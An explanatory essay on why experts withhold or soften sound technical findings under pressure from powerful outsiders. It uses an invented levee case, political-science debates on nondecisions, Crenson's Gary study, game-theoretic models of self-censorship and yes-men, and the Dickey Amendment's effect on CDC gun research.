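# Self-censorship of technical analysis under pressure from powerful outside actors

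## What it means for experts to censor their own analysis

Self-censorship of technical analysis happens when experts, without being told to, withhold or soften a finding they believe is sound because they expect someone powerful outside their organisation to punish them or their employer for it. Technical analysis here means expert work that uses evidence to estimate, test or compare something, such as a risk assessment, a forecast, an engineering study or an evaluation of an AI model. The powerful outsider may be a legislator who sets an agency's budget, an industry that can move its plants elsewhere, a government about to take office, or a large member state of a body such as the International Monetary Fund. Any of them can reduce the experts' funding, access, staff or standing.

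Self-censorship is hard to study because an expert who decides alone to drop a piece of work may leave no record, whereas an order to bury a report usually leaves a memo or at least a witness. The people who would have used the finding don't know that they lack it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether anyone can show that power is being exercised when nothing visible happens, and much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from that argument.

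### Four things to establish

In an invented case, a hydrologist in a state flood office recalculates the chance that a levee above a small town will fail in a given year. She gets 1 in 50, while the office's published figure is 1 in 200. The senator who chairs the committee that funds the office is backing a housing development behind that levee, and last year he cut the state geologist's survey budget after an unwelcome landslide map. The hydrologist saves her draft in a folder and goes on to other work.

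To call this self-censorship, an investigator has to show four things.

1. The analysis existed, or its author was ready to do it. Here there is a draft. A hydrologist with the river data, the model and the time would also qualify without one. A hydrologist who might have looked into the levee some day would not.
2. The author thought it sound. She need not be right about the levee, but she has to believe the 1 in 50.
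3. The author expected a penalty from an outside actor. She can be wrong about this too: perhaps the senator would have shrugged.
4. That expectation caused the silence. Without the senator, she would have circulated the draft.

The same four conditions apply to softening. If she publishes but, because of the senator, leaves out the number and writes only that the risk is "somewhat higher than earlier estimates suggested," she has still censored herself.

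Causation is the hardest condition to judge, because people often have more than one reason for keeping quiet. Suppose the office also forbids anyone to release a figure without readings from a second river gauge, and the second gauge is broken. The draft then stays in the folder with or without the senator. In *Power*, the political theorist Steven Lukes (1974) calls power "operative" when it would have been enough to change what someone does, even though something else was also enough, and "effective" when it actually makes the difference. The four conditions require effective power, a strict standard that excludes the hydrologist with the broken gauge even if she was terrified.

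### Silences that look the same from outside

Small changes to the levee story would make it an example of a different kind of silence, and a reader of the flood office's website could not tell these kinds apart.

| Kind of silence | The levee story, altered | Why it is something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered suppression | The director tells the hydrologist to drop the levee work. | Someone with authority gave an explicit instruction. |
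| Capture | After ten years of working alongside the developers she sees the river as they do, chooses gentler assumptions and gets 1 in 200. | She believes the published figure, so she has no dissent to withhold. |
| Groupthink | Her team settled on 1 in 200 early, and she swallows her doubts to keep the peace. | The pressure comes from colleagues. No outsider figures in it. |
| Honest change of mind | She finds that she misread a gauge and withdraws the 1 in 50. | She no longer thinks the analysis sound. |
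| Legitimate secrecy | The draft shows where a small explosive charge would breach the levee, so the office sends it only to the engineers and police who need it. | The people who can act on the finding get it, and the reason for restricting it is a danger in the contents. |

Real cases are less clear-cut. A director who asks whether this is the right year for a levee report has not given an order, and may only be passing on a personal guess about how the senator would react.

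Capture is the hardest of these to separate from fear, because a captured regulator and a frightened one can act in the same way. *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* (Greer, 1974) describes an example from Gary, Indiana, a steel city. According to Greer, the state's Stream Pollution Control Board had always included a representative of a major steel company, and it set lax limits for the river beside the U.S. Steel mill. When the city's health commissioner asked the board to test samples from that river, it refused, and one of the key officials behind the refusal soon became director of environmental control at another steel company. Greer's evidence doesn't show whether the board's staff feared the steel industry or agreed with it. To decide, one would need to know what they thought in private, from drafts, letters or what they said after leaving. Fear can also turn into agreement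 over time, because someone who has shelved findings out of fear may find it more comfortable to believe that the findings were weak.

A chilling effect is the loss, across many people, of permitted speech or research that follows a vague rule, a threat or the punishment of others. American judges made the phrase familiar in free-speech cases of the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose the senator passes a law forbidding flood office staff to "engage in land-use advocacy". An estimate of levee failure is almost certainly still legal, but the hydrologist and her thirty colleagues can't be sure, so they all start to avoid studying levees near planned housing. Each of them is self-censoring, and the chilling effect is everything the state fails to learn as a result. It can also include losses with other causes, as when the office's lawyer blocks a study or a good modeller takes a job elsewhere.

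### The rule of anticipated reactions

The hydrologist's own forecast of what the senator would do links the senator to the folder. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction. How people expect a powerful actor to respond can change their behaviour even though the actor has given no order. The term goes back to Carl Friedrich's *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). Friedrich was trying to define influence, and found it elusive because it mostly changes people's conduct without any outward sign of change.

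Friedrich's main example came from the British Foreign Office. When asked how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official there, could think of only one case in which the public had forced the office to change course, a dispute over Venezuela, implying that the public hardly mattered. Friedrich thought Crowe had overlooked the influence of reactions that officials anticipated. They deliberated almost daily about how the public or Parliament would respond to a move, and they rarely had to reverse themselves because they guessed well. Friedrich's gravest example was the approach to war in 1914. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, held back from making Britain's position clear because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that it was ready to fight Germany. Friedrich accepted that Grey had read the politics correctly, but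 still called the influence "of the most fatal sort."

Friedrich inferred from this that if an individual or group has visibly forced the reversal of even one decision, its influence probably runs through many other decisions in the same setting. A rare public event is thus a clue to many private ones. In the levee story, a newspaper could report only the cut to the geologist's budget, but Friedrich would have expected its effects to turn up in offices all over the state capital. This inference gives a reason to look for such influence, but it can't establish whether that influence led the hydrologist to shelve the draft.

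Anticipated reactions are not inherently sinister. Robert Dahl, in his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut, counted them as a democratic strength because elected officials think about the next election, so voters influence decisions they never hear about. Lukes answered that the same mechanism can work for an elite by keeping politicians away from proposals that a powerful group is known to dislike. Technical findings raise a narrower problem. Voters and senators have a right to a say in whether the state builds houses behind a levee, but the chance that the levee will fail doesn't depend on what they want, and adjusting the estimate to suit them makes it worse.

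Dahl examined who got their way in decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people won on different issues. He concluded that power in the city was dispersed, a position known as pluralism. In *Two Faces of Power*, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1962) objected that his method could detect only disputes that had reached the point of decision. They argued that power has a second face, which is exercised when someone confines public debate to matters that don't threaten them. They later called the result a "nondecision". In one of their illustrations, which is close to the hydrologist's case, a professor alone in his office resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting, but says nothing when the moment comes. Perhaps he fears looking disloyal, expects to be in a minority of one, or thinks his proposal would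 be shelved for good. Only some of those reasons involve a penalty, which is why the four conditions cover the reason for the silence as well as the silence itself.

### Gary and East Chicago

Bachrach and Baratz had offered an argument and some illustrations. Matthew Crenson set out to test their idea in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which grew partly out of his 1969 University of Chicago dissertation on "non-issues" in city politics. He wanted to know why many American cities with filthy air had for years failed to treat it as a political problem. He first showed that the actual level of pollution and the social make-up of the population could not fully account for which cities took up the issue.

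He then compared Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control its air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. According to Lukes's summary, Crenson explained this by two differences between the cities. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies, none as dominant. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its ordinance.

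In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel held up an air pollution law for years with little visible effort. At first nobody raised the subject. The town owed its prosperity to the company, people took its power for granted, and that reputation was enough to keep them quiet. Later, largely because of the threat of state or federal action, local activists did raise it and tried to get the company to take a position. One of them recalled that the executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, "and pat you on the head", then do nothing for or against the activists' efforts. The activist thought an open fight would have helped by giving people something to rally against. When the city finally drafted its ordinance, U.S. Steel influenced the contents without, in Crenson's telling, taking any action on it.

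Crenson writes that U.S. Steel "seldom intervened directly", which is more careful than Lukes's statement that the company managed all this without acting or entering politics. Crenson's wording allows for an occasional phone call. Such calls did happen in that part of Indiana, according to *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"*, a post on a state history blog. Carl Weigand, an air pollution official dealing with a metal smelter near Gary, said in 1969 that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and enforcement would stop. A historian with the right witness can find a threat like that, but Crenson claims that U.S. Steel hardly needed to make one in Gary.

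Two cities that differ in two ways can't show which difference mattered, so Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was generally less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, because clean air benefits everyone a little and costs a few firms a lot, while party machines preferred favours they could give to particular people. But where industry had a great reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because the party then had a reason to bargain with industry. This makes it harder to attribute Gary's delay to its strong party. The evidence about industry's reputation is more consistent than the evidence about parties, and it is the part relevant to self-censorship.

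### Can anyone infer power from inaction?

Pluralists had a serious objection to this line of work. Nelson Polsby pointed out in 1963 that for every event, infinitely many things did not happen, so somebody has to choose which of them count. He would accept outcomes that a significant number of people in the town wanted and failed to get, but not a list drawn up by an outside observer, who would tend to find what she was looking for. Raymond Wolfinger added in 1971 that even with a good theory of what people would do if left alone, an observer can't tell from their inaction whether somebody's power stopped them or the theory was wrong.

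Crenson's reply is to compare Gary with East Chicago instead of relying on a theory. East Chicago, a similar town with equally bad air but no dominant company, passed an ordinance thirteen years earlier, which gives some reason to think Gary would have acted sooner without U.S. Steel. His data from 51 cities make it less likely that the difference between the two towns was a fluke, although towns with powerful industries may differ from other towns in ways his interviews did not capture.

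Lukes argues that power of this kind can exist even when it is hard to demonstrate. To demonstrate it, an investigator has to give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have acted differently, and identify how someone stopped them. Lukes thinks Crenson did both for Gary, since people would rather not breathe poison and the company's reputation explains why they did not say so. But he concedes that Gary is an unusually easy case and that evidence of this sort is never conclusive.

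His argument has a weakness he acknowledged, which is that it assumes the town could have had clean air without losing jobs. Greer's study of water pollution in Gary a few years later suggests that people at city hall were far from sure of that. A new mayor had promised a water pollution ordinance in 1967 and then did nothing. Greer gives five reasons. The mayor lacked control of the health board and the council, his aides gave the matter low priority, voters were not pressing for it, and officials knew little about the state of the river. The fifth was a "tacit fear" of a quarrel with U.S. Steel, mostly because the company might leave. Greer thought the fear had some basis, since the cost of pollution equipment often counted in decisions to close older mills. So an official who kept quiet may have been frightened, or may have sincerely concluded that Gary was better off with a dirty river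 and a working mill. This is a form of Wolfinger's problem that comparing cities can't easily solve.

Geoffrey Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, argued that the word "nondecision" conflates silences that someone covertly brings about with silences that result from the general bias of a political system. He also thought the ordinary study of decisions could explain everything the concept was meant to explain. He seems right on the first point, which is a good reason to call a silence self-censorship only when we can identify a particular outside actor and a particular penalty the expert expected.

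The second point has more force against Crenson than against a study of experts, because experts often leave a record of a demand they decided not to make, and most citizens of Gary did not. The hydrologist's dated draft, which includes a number, would satisfy even Polsby. It shows an outcome that someone on the spot was pursuing, so no outsider has to stipulate what she ought to have studied. Her choice to stop is also a decision, and researchers can study it with Debnam's ordinary methods if they get to see the folder. Wolfinger is harder to satisfy, because the folder proves that she stopped but not why. Unless she wrote down her reason or told somebody, pressure from the senator remains one of several possible explanations.

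## When staying silent pays: a model of one expert's choice

A model can show how much fear of the senator would have been enough to make the hydrologist put her draft away, and what would have changed her mind, but it can't establish why she did it. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) built such a model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* for citizens, employees and social media users who disagree with whoever has power over them. A technical expert with an unwelcome draft faces much the same choice, although the paper isn't about technical experts.

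The model has one authority and many individuals. Each individual works out how the authority would probably react and picks the level of dissent that leaves them best off. The results for individuals also hold when people have only rough estimates of the authority's habits, which matters because the hydrologist may be wrong about the senator.

### Five quantities and two kinds of penalty

Two numbers describe the individual and three describe the authority. The levee values are illustrative.

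| Quantity | Meaning | Levee example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desired dissent, d | How far the person would go if nobody could punish them, from 0 to 1 | 0.8: publish the 1 in 50 and spell out what it means for the housing |
| Boldness, b | How much the person cares about acting on their view, relative to avoiding punishment | 1 for the hydrologist, 2 for a bolder colleague with the same finding |
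| Tolerance, t | The most dissent the authority lets pass | 0.2: a sentence calling the risk "somewhat higher" |
| Surveillance, v | The chance that the authority notices even the faintest dissent | 0.3 |
| Severity, s | The size of the penalty | 1, to begin with |

The person then chooses how much dissent to express, a, anywhere between 0 and d. Louder dissent is easier to notice:

chance of detection = v + (1 − v) × a

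With surveillance of 0.3, the senator's staff would notice the full finding with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. They would notice the vague sentence less than half the time. Even then it would do no harm, because the authority punishes dissent only when it sees it and the dissent exceeds its tolerance, and the vague sentence is within that tolerance.

Daymude and colleagues consider two punishment rules. Under uniform punishment, every offence carries the same penalty s, as when a government withdraws press access from any reporter it regards as antagonistic. Under proportional punishment, the penalty is s × (a − t), so it grows with the amount by which a exceeds t, like a speeding fine.

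What the person gets in the end is

utility = b × (1 − d + a) − penalty

Someone who expresses everything they want to (a = d) gets the full b, less any penalty. Each step back reduces what they get, and reduces it more for a bold person.

### The same finding, two people

Under uniform punishment, the expert's best choice is always either to say everything or to say as much as the authority tolerates and no more. This is because anything in between already risks the full penalty, and utility changes linearly with how much the expert says beyond the tolerated limit.

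The bolder colleague gets 2 × 1 − 0.86 = 1.14 from publishing in full. Retreating to the vague sentence would give him 2 × 0.4 = 0.80, so he publishes. The hydrologist gets 1 − 0.86 = 0.14 from publishing and 0.40 from retreating, so she retreats. Both have the same evidence and face the same senator, who is equally likely to notice either of them.

If severity doubles to 2, the colleague's expected penalty becomes 1.72. Publishing is then worth 0.28 to him and silence is worth 0.80, so he stays silent too.

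In general, people whose desired dissent is no higher than t are *compliant*: they say all they want to and nobody minds. Of the rest, a person is *defiant* and speaks in full if their boldness exceeds (1 − v) × s and their desired dissent exceeds

(b × t + v × s) / (b − (1 − v) × s)

Everyone else self-censors down to t. At the original severity, the colleague's threshold is 0.54. He would publish an alarming finding of 0.8 but withhold a moderately worrying one of 0.4, because the penalty is the same for both and the moderate finding isn't worth incurring it. The hydrologist's threshold is 1.67, which is above the top of the scale, so no finding, however bad, would get her to speak. To defy this senator, an expert needs a boldness above s / (1 − t), which here is 1.25.

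A senator who tolerates slightly stronger statements can end up hearing a weaker one, because a mild statement becomes a more acceptable substitute for the full finding. Suppose the colleague's finding is a 0.6 and the senator tolerates statements up to 0.2. Publishing the full finding instead of stopping at 0.2 gains the colleague 0.80 and carries an expected penalty of 0.72, so he publishes it. If the tolerance rises to 0.3, the gain falls to 0.60 while the expected penalty stays at 0.72, so he states only 0.3.

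### Softening instead of silence

Now suppose the senator punishes in proportion, with severity 2. A louder statement is both likelier to attract notice and costlier if it does, so the expected penalty rises faster and faster as the statement gets stronger. That creates a best stopping point somewhere in the middle:

½ × [t + (b − v × s) / ((1 − v) × s)]

For the colleague, this comes to ½ × (0.2 + 1.4/1.4) = 0.6. He softens his finding from 0.8 to 0.6, which is worth 1.02 to him, compared with 0.97 for the full version and 0.80 for the vague sentence. The hydrologist's stopping point is 0.24, barely past the line.

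This reverses the earlier pattern. The colleague publishes any finding up to 0.6 unchanged and trims anything higher to 0.6. His report is the same whether he found 0.6, 0.8 or 0.95, even though those differences matter when deciding whether to build houses behind the levee. This kind of softening happens only when surveillance is imperfect. If the senator saw everything, experts whose boldness at least matched the severity of the penalty would publish their findings in full, and everyone else would retreat to the line.

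Experts may not know whether they face uniform or proportional punishment. A senator who would abolish the modelling group over any embarrassment punishes uniformly, while one who would cut its budget according to the size of the embarrassment punishes proportionally. The cut to the geologist's survey could have come from either rule.

### An authority that adjusts its policy

So far the senator's policy has been fixed. Daymude and colleagues also let the authority choose its policy, and assume it dislikes both the total dissent people express and the total punishment it has to hand out. It can always get both to zero by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it, and threatening a penalty large enough to deter the boldest person in the population. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to punish anyone. An observer who counted punishments would find none,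 much as Crenson found few interventions by U.S. Steel in Gary.

A real authority doesn't know how bold everyone is and usually can't impose such a policy overnight. In the simulations, it therefore starts with a random moderate policy and adjusts it in rounds that each represent days to weeks. Each round, it makes a small change to tolerance, surveillance or severity, chosen at random. It keeps the change if its total costs don't rise and reverses it otherwise.

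One run had 100,000 individuals under uniform punishment, with an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2. The authority began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it, and everybody said what they liked. Cracking down would have meant punishing most of the population, so the authority became more tolerant instead, and by about round 250 it tolerated everything. Then it began to lower its tolerance, and surveillance and severity slowly rose as well. People with strong views dissented a little less to avoid punishment, then less again as tolerance kept falling. The boldest held out longer, and punishments spiked around round 750 before these people also gave in. By round 5,000 there was almost no dissent left.

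When Daymude and colleagues raised average boldness to 8, the authority stayed close to full tolerance and found no policy that suppressed dissent within those 5,000 rounds. They then ran the simulation 50 times for each of a wide range of combinations of average dissent and average boldness, and the split between suppression and tolerance kept appearing. Under proportional punishment, the dividing line was an average boldness of about 1.2. Under uniform punishment, the time to suppression grew faster than boldness did.

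Early willingness to bear punishment matters because the authority sets penalties by trial and error. If it tries a harsher penalty while many people still defy it, the burden of punishing them outweighs the value of the silence it gains, and it withdraws the change. If most people have already retreated, the same change adds almost no burden, so the authority keeps it and tries a harsher one. People who go quiet early thus make it easier to punish those who don't. Daymude and colleagues link this to the historian Timothy Snyder's advice, "Do not obey in advance."

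That result applies to populations and is weak advice for any one expert, because a single bold person among 100,000 bears the full penalty and hardly changes the authority's burden. The result also depends on punishment being a burden for the authority. That is plausible for a state that has to arrest people, but a senator who cuts a survey budget saves money, may please the developers, and frightens every other office in the capital with one vote. When punishment is that easy, early defiance does much less to deter it.

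### What the model leaves out

The utility formula gives speaking the same value whether or not anyone listens, but most experts care whether their findings are heeded. The hydrologist wants to prevent drownings, so a published estimate is worth much more to her if it would stop the housing than if the builders have already poured the foundations. An expert may keep quiet under a very mild threat if she expects officials to ignore her finding, but speak under a severe one if she expects it to save a town. The model could account for this through boldness, but boldness would then vary with each report rather than being a fixed trait of the person.

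The individuals in the main model also ignore each other. *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige* (Hauk, 2022) models people with unorthodox views who are less likely to voice them when their peers hold back. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues added social influence by letting each person drift towards the average of their neighbours. Since very bold people with strong views are rare, this nearly always made the outspoken more cautious. The exception was a network in which the outspoken were far better connected than everyone else.

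The third omission is probably the most serious for a flood office. The model penalizes only the person who spoke, whereas a senator who controls a budget punishes the whole office. This makes an expert who cares about his colleagues easier to silence than a selfish one. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each person in the office. The bolder colleague, who goes quiet only when the penalty exceeds about 1.4, would speak if he counted only his own loss. But if he has thirty co-workers and cares about each one's loss a tenth as much as his own, the penalty he weighs is 0.5 + 30 × 0.05 = 2, and he keeps to the vague sentence.

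### Yes men

The model only works if the authority wants less dissent. Two older arguments from economics lead to a similar result even when the boss or client sincerely wants the truth.

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) looks at workers whose supervisors judge them subjectively, with no hard measure of performance. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the paper's logic. A boss needs an estimate of some quantity and wants to reward a worker for the effort that a good estimate takes. Nobody will ever learn the true value, so the boss can't pay for accuracy. But the boss has a rough estimate, and a worker who has tried hard should usually land nearer to it than one who has guessed, so the boss pays for closeness to that estimate. A worker who can find out what the boss thinks then gains by moving the report toward it, and earns as much from time spent studying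 the boss as from time spent studying the problem.

Levee failure estimates suit this argument unusually well because a decade without a failure is weak evidence for one estimate over another. A levee with a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year has about an 82% chance of lasting ten years, and one with a 1 in 200 chance has about a 95% chance. If the director suspects the risk is about 1 in 200, the hydrologist who reports 1 in 50 looks careless for much of her career, even if she is right.

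The boss in Prendergast's model makes no threat and would be better off with honest reports. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to drop incentive pay altogether, even though it then gets less effort, because a worker who gains nothing by agreeing with the boss has no reason to distort the truth. He also argued that the incentive to conform tends to make decision-making more centralised.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disputed the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a suitably designed contract can get a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. So the problem lies in the contracts people write rather than in subjective judgement as such, though a state flood office seems unlikely to have such a finely tuned contract.

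A post on Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide their opinion until the work is in, because a worker who knows it has no need to investigate. Yet bosses surrounded by yes men tend to announce their opinions. One explanation in the post is that these bosses' own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. That seems right, and it applies outside firms too. If a legislative committee rates the flood office by how well its reports fit what the committee already believes, the director has a reason to tell the staff what those beliefs are. The result would count as self-censorship in the sense used here only when the judge is outside the organisation, as the committee is.

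An expert also has some incentive to speak up. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the worker knows how good their information is, contradicting the boss can make them look talented.

### Honest advisers who sound like biased ones

In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) starts from a different worry, that a statement reveals something about the speaker. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. A racist would also advise against affirmative action. If she gives her real opinion, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount what she says on other subjects. Morris showed that she may therefore misreport her view even if she cares only about good policy.

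The argument starts with the last decision and works backwards. In this example, a county planner must decide how tightly to restrict building behind two levees, one this year and one next. Each levee has a 50% chance of being unsafe. An adviser tests each one and gets the right answer 75% of the time. The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest and shares his goals, and a 50% chance that she opposes building and wants every levee to look dangerous. After each decision, the planner learns whether that levee is safe.

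1. At the second levee the adviser has no future reputation to protect. An honest adviser reports what she found, and an opponent of building says "unsafe" regardless. The planner gives a warning more weight the more he trusts her. With full trust, a warning raises his estimate of danger from 50% to 75%. With 50% trust it raises it only to 58%.
2. Both types therefore want to arrive at the second levee with a good reputation.
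3. At the first levee, the opponent must say "unsafe" more often than the honest adviser does. If she didn't, a warning would do no harm to anyone's reputation, and then she would have every reason to warn all the time.
4. So a warning always counts against the person who gives it. Suppose the opponent cares equally about the two levees, in which case she always warns. The planner's trust in an adviser who warns then falls from 50% to 20% if the levee proves safe. If it proves unsafe, and she was right, his trust still falls, to 43%. An adviser who says "safe" earns complete trust, even if she turns out to be wrong, because no opponent of building would have said it.
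5. An honest adviser who has found the first levee unsafe must choose between a better decision now and more influence later. If the later decisions matter enough to her, she says "safe".

When honest advisers call levees safe whatever they found, the planner learns little from hearing "safe" and suspects even more strongly that a warning comes from an opponent. Opponents then have less to gain from warning too. Morris proved that if the second decision is important enough relative to the first, the planner learns nothing at all in the first round, including whether the adviser is honest.

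Information is lost completely only when the present decision is relatively minor. An adviser who thinks the first levee matters most will tell the truth about it and accept the reputational damage. But an expert early in her career has many later levees to think about, and Morris found that informative advice can also break down in an endlessly repeated version of the game, even when the honest adviser is extremely patient.

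The planner's suspicion can also make a biased adviser behave better in the first round, and it helps the planner learn what kind of adviser he has. Morris could not say in general whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest warnings. His result also requires the suspected bias to run in one known direction. If the planner were equally worried about friends of the developers, an honest adviser in this simple game could safely report what she found. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) examines the opposite case, in which concern for reputation pushes experts towards unpopular positions.

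Morris's adviser gives an opinion that nobody can check. In *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, Orzach (2025) found that the problem can survive even when the expert has data to show. In his model, the expert can withhold a finding but can't invent one. Suppose that when a levee is weak, hydrologists who oppose building find the evidence 60% of the time, because they go looking for it, and honest hydrologists find it 30% of the time. A planner who thought there was a 50% chance that his hydrologist was honest should lower that to a third when she shows him the evidence, however solid it is, because an opponent is twice as likely to have found it. An expert who cares enough about her reputation therefore keeps the evidence to herself. She can do so safely because the planner can't tell an expert who is hiding something from one who found nothing. Orzach's result changes if experts commit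 to disclosure before they see the data.

Nobody makes a threat in Morris's or Orzach's model, so a decision-maker's good intentions don't rule out self-censorship. The planner might not hear about the levee even though he wants the truth and would never cut anyone's budget.

### What a decision-maker can infer from silence

If the planner has heard nothing about a levee, how reassured he should be depends on how likely the expert would have been to report a flaw if there were one.

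Take 1,000 levees, of which 300 have a serious flaw, so that the chance for any one of them is 30% before anybody looks. Assume that experts never report a flaw that isn't there. If the expert would report a real flaw 90% of the time, she stays silent about 30 of the flawed levees and all 700 sound ones. Of the 730 levees she says nothing about, 30 have a flaw, or 4%. Her silence is worth a lot. If she would report a flaw only 20% of the time, she stays silent about 240 flawed levees and 700 sound ones. The chance is now 240 in 940, or 26%, and the planner has learned almost nothing. For a starting probability p and a reporting rate r, the formula is

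chance of a flaw after silence = p × (1 − r) / [p × (1 − r) + (1 − p)]

The reporting rate depends on the chance that the expert finds the flaw and the chance that she then tells anyone. A planner can judge her ability to find flaws partly from her training and record, but it is much harder for him to know whether she would speak up, which matters just as much. A brilliant hydrologist who is afraid of the senator can have the same 20% reporting rate as an incompetent one who fears nobody.

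One expert's silence is weak evidence. The silence of twenty is strong evidence if each has separate reasons for speaking or staying silent, but not if they all fear the same senator.

Suppose every expert in an office would report a flaw 90% of the time when unafraid and never when afraid. Suppose also that the experts are either all afraid or all unafraid, and that the probability they are afraid is 7 in 9. Each expert's overall reporting rate is then 20%, as before. The table compares that office with one where experts have the same 20% rate but decide independently.

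| Number of silent experts | Chance of a flaw if they decide independently | Chance of a flaw if they share one fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 12% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 25% |

Of the 300 flawed levees, about 233 belong to offices where everyone is too afraid to speak, however many people work there. Extra experts help only with the other 67, and one unafraid expert already catches most of those. So the chance of a flaw never falls below 25%. Twenty experts who all rely on the same broken river gauge would produce a similar result, and the planner could not tell from outside whether the experts were afraid or had all missed the flaw.

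A visible punishment is likely to produce this kind of shared fear, since everyone in the flood office read about the geologist's budget in the same newspaper. The planner would learn far more from one competent expert whom the senator can't punish. If she would report an existing flaw 90% of the time and she also reports none, the chance of a flaw drops from 26% to about 3%.

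## How experts learn what a powerful outsider will punish

The hydrologist learned from a newspaper story about another office's budget what the senator punishes. Powerful outsiders also signal what they will punish through vague rules, private phone calls and attacks on one named person.

A vague rule is public, so it reaches everyone in a field, but it doesn't specify which work is dangerous. A budget cut can be more specific than its wording. If a legislature cuts an office's budget by exactly what the office spent on landslide maps last year, the staff will understand that the maps were the target. A private call can be the most precise signal, since the caller can name both the topic and the penalty, but few people hear it and it may leave no record. When one named person is penalized, such as through a misconduct complaint or a demand that their employer dismiss them, colleagues can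 imagine the same thing happening to them.

Firearms research in the United States provides well-documented examples of rules, funding cuts and the naming of specific targets. The best-known example of a private call comes from NASA, but the evidence for it is much thinner.

### Why a vague rule can silence more than a ban

The invented law forbids flood office staff to "engage in land-use advocacy". Suppose the office could do ten studies, ranked from 1 (recalibrating a river gauge) to 10 (estimating the chance that the levee behind the senator's favoured housing fails). If the law instead clearly banned studies 8, 9 and 10, the state would lose those three, and the staff could do the other seven without worrying.

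Under the vague law, the staff have to guess where the line is. Suppose they think the lowest forbidden study is equally likely to be number 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10. On average this law also forbids three studies, but study 6 now has a 20% chance of being over the line, study 7 has a 40% chance, and so on up to certainty for study 10. If the penalty would hurt ten times as much as a study is worth, the expected penalty for even study 6 is twice its value, so the staff drop studies 6 through 10.

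This depends on a heavy penalty. If the penalty were only one and a half times the value of a study, the staff would risk study number 8, where the expected loss is 0.9 of a study's value, and the vague law would stop only two studies. Vagueness suppresses the most work when the outsider can threaten something much bigger than that work, such as a whole office's budget.

A vague rule is also hard to correct. Staff would learn what gets punished if someone broke the rule, but each would rather somebody else did it first. The rule's author can also truthfully deny having banned anything.

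### Guns in the home

In 1993 Arthur Kellermann, Frederick Rivara and colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that compared people killed at home with neighbours of the same sex, race and age range. Having a gun in the home was associated with roughly 2.7 times the odds of a homicide there. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, had funded the study. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's largest gun-rights group, soon began a campaign against what it called "anti-gun propaganda" at the CDC's injury centre.

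The economist John Lott, a prominent critic of this literature, disputes the finding. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) argued to a House subcommittee that people in more danger are more likely to arm themselves, so the comparison resembles blaming hospitals because people who died had often been in one. That is a reasonable worry about this kind of study, and adjusting for factors such as drug and alcohol problems only partly addresses it. But experts who withhold work they believe is sound are censoring themselves even if the work is flawed, and these researchers believed theirs was sound.

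The NRA had already targeted the researchers personally. In 1992 its research coordinator accused CDC researchers of "blatantly antiscientific research" and asked an office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to investigate. The office reviewed their work and took the matter no further, according to *Access Denied*, a 2013 report by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigned for tighter gun laws. Rivara told The World (2015) that the office handled only two or three such reviews a year, and that the complaint cast doubt on the researchers' scientific credentials. Even a failed complaint like this one can penalize scientists. In WNYC's *How the NRA Twisted Gun Science and Silenced Researchers*, Rivara described the episode as "really chilling" for work on the subject.

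In October 1995 ten senators, including Richard Shelby of Alabama, who also figures in the NASA case, asked Congress to abolish the injury centre. The next summer Jay Dickey, an Arkansas congressman who called himself "the NRA's point person in Congress", added a provision to the CDC's spending bill under which no CDC injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The House voted 263 to 158 to keep the provision, known as the Dickey Amendment, and President Clinton signed the bill on 30 September 1996.

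Existing rules already barred the CDC from political advocacy, so on a literal reading the amendment changed almost nothing. Officials had to work out why Congress had passed it. One clue was that the same bill took $2.6 million from the injury centre, exactly what the centre had spent on firearm research the year before. Kellermann and Rivara later wrote that Congress restored the sum but earmarked it for traumatic brain injury. If so, the government saved nothing overall, which suggests that the cut was not meant to save money.

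### What CDC officials did

The World quotes Kellermann as writing that nobody in the federal government "was willing to risk his or her career or the agency's funding" to find out what the amendment allowed. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre from 1994 to 1999, says in *Access Denied* that the centre had never done advocacy, but that the new language "scared people".

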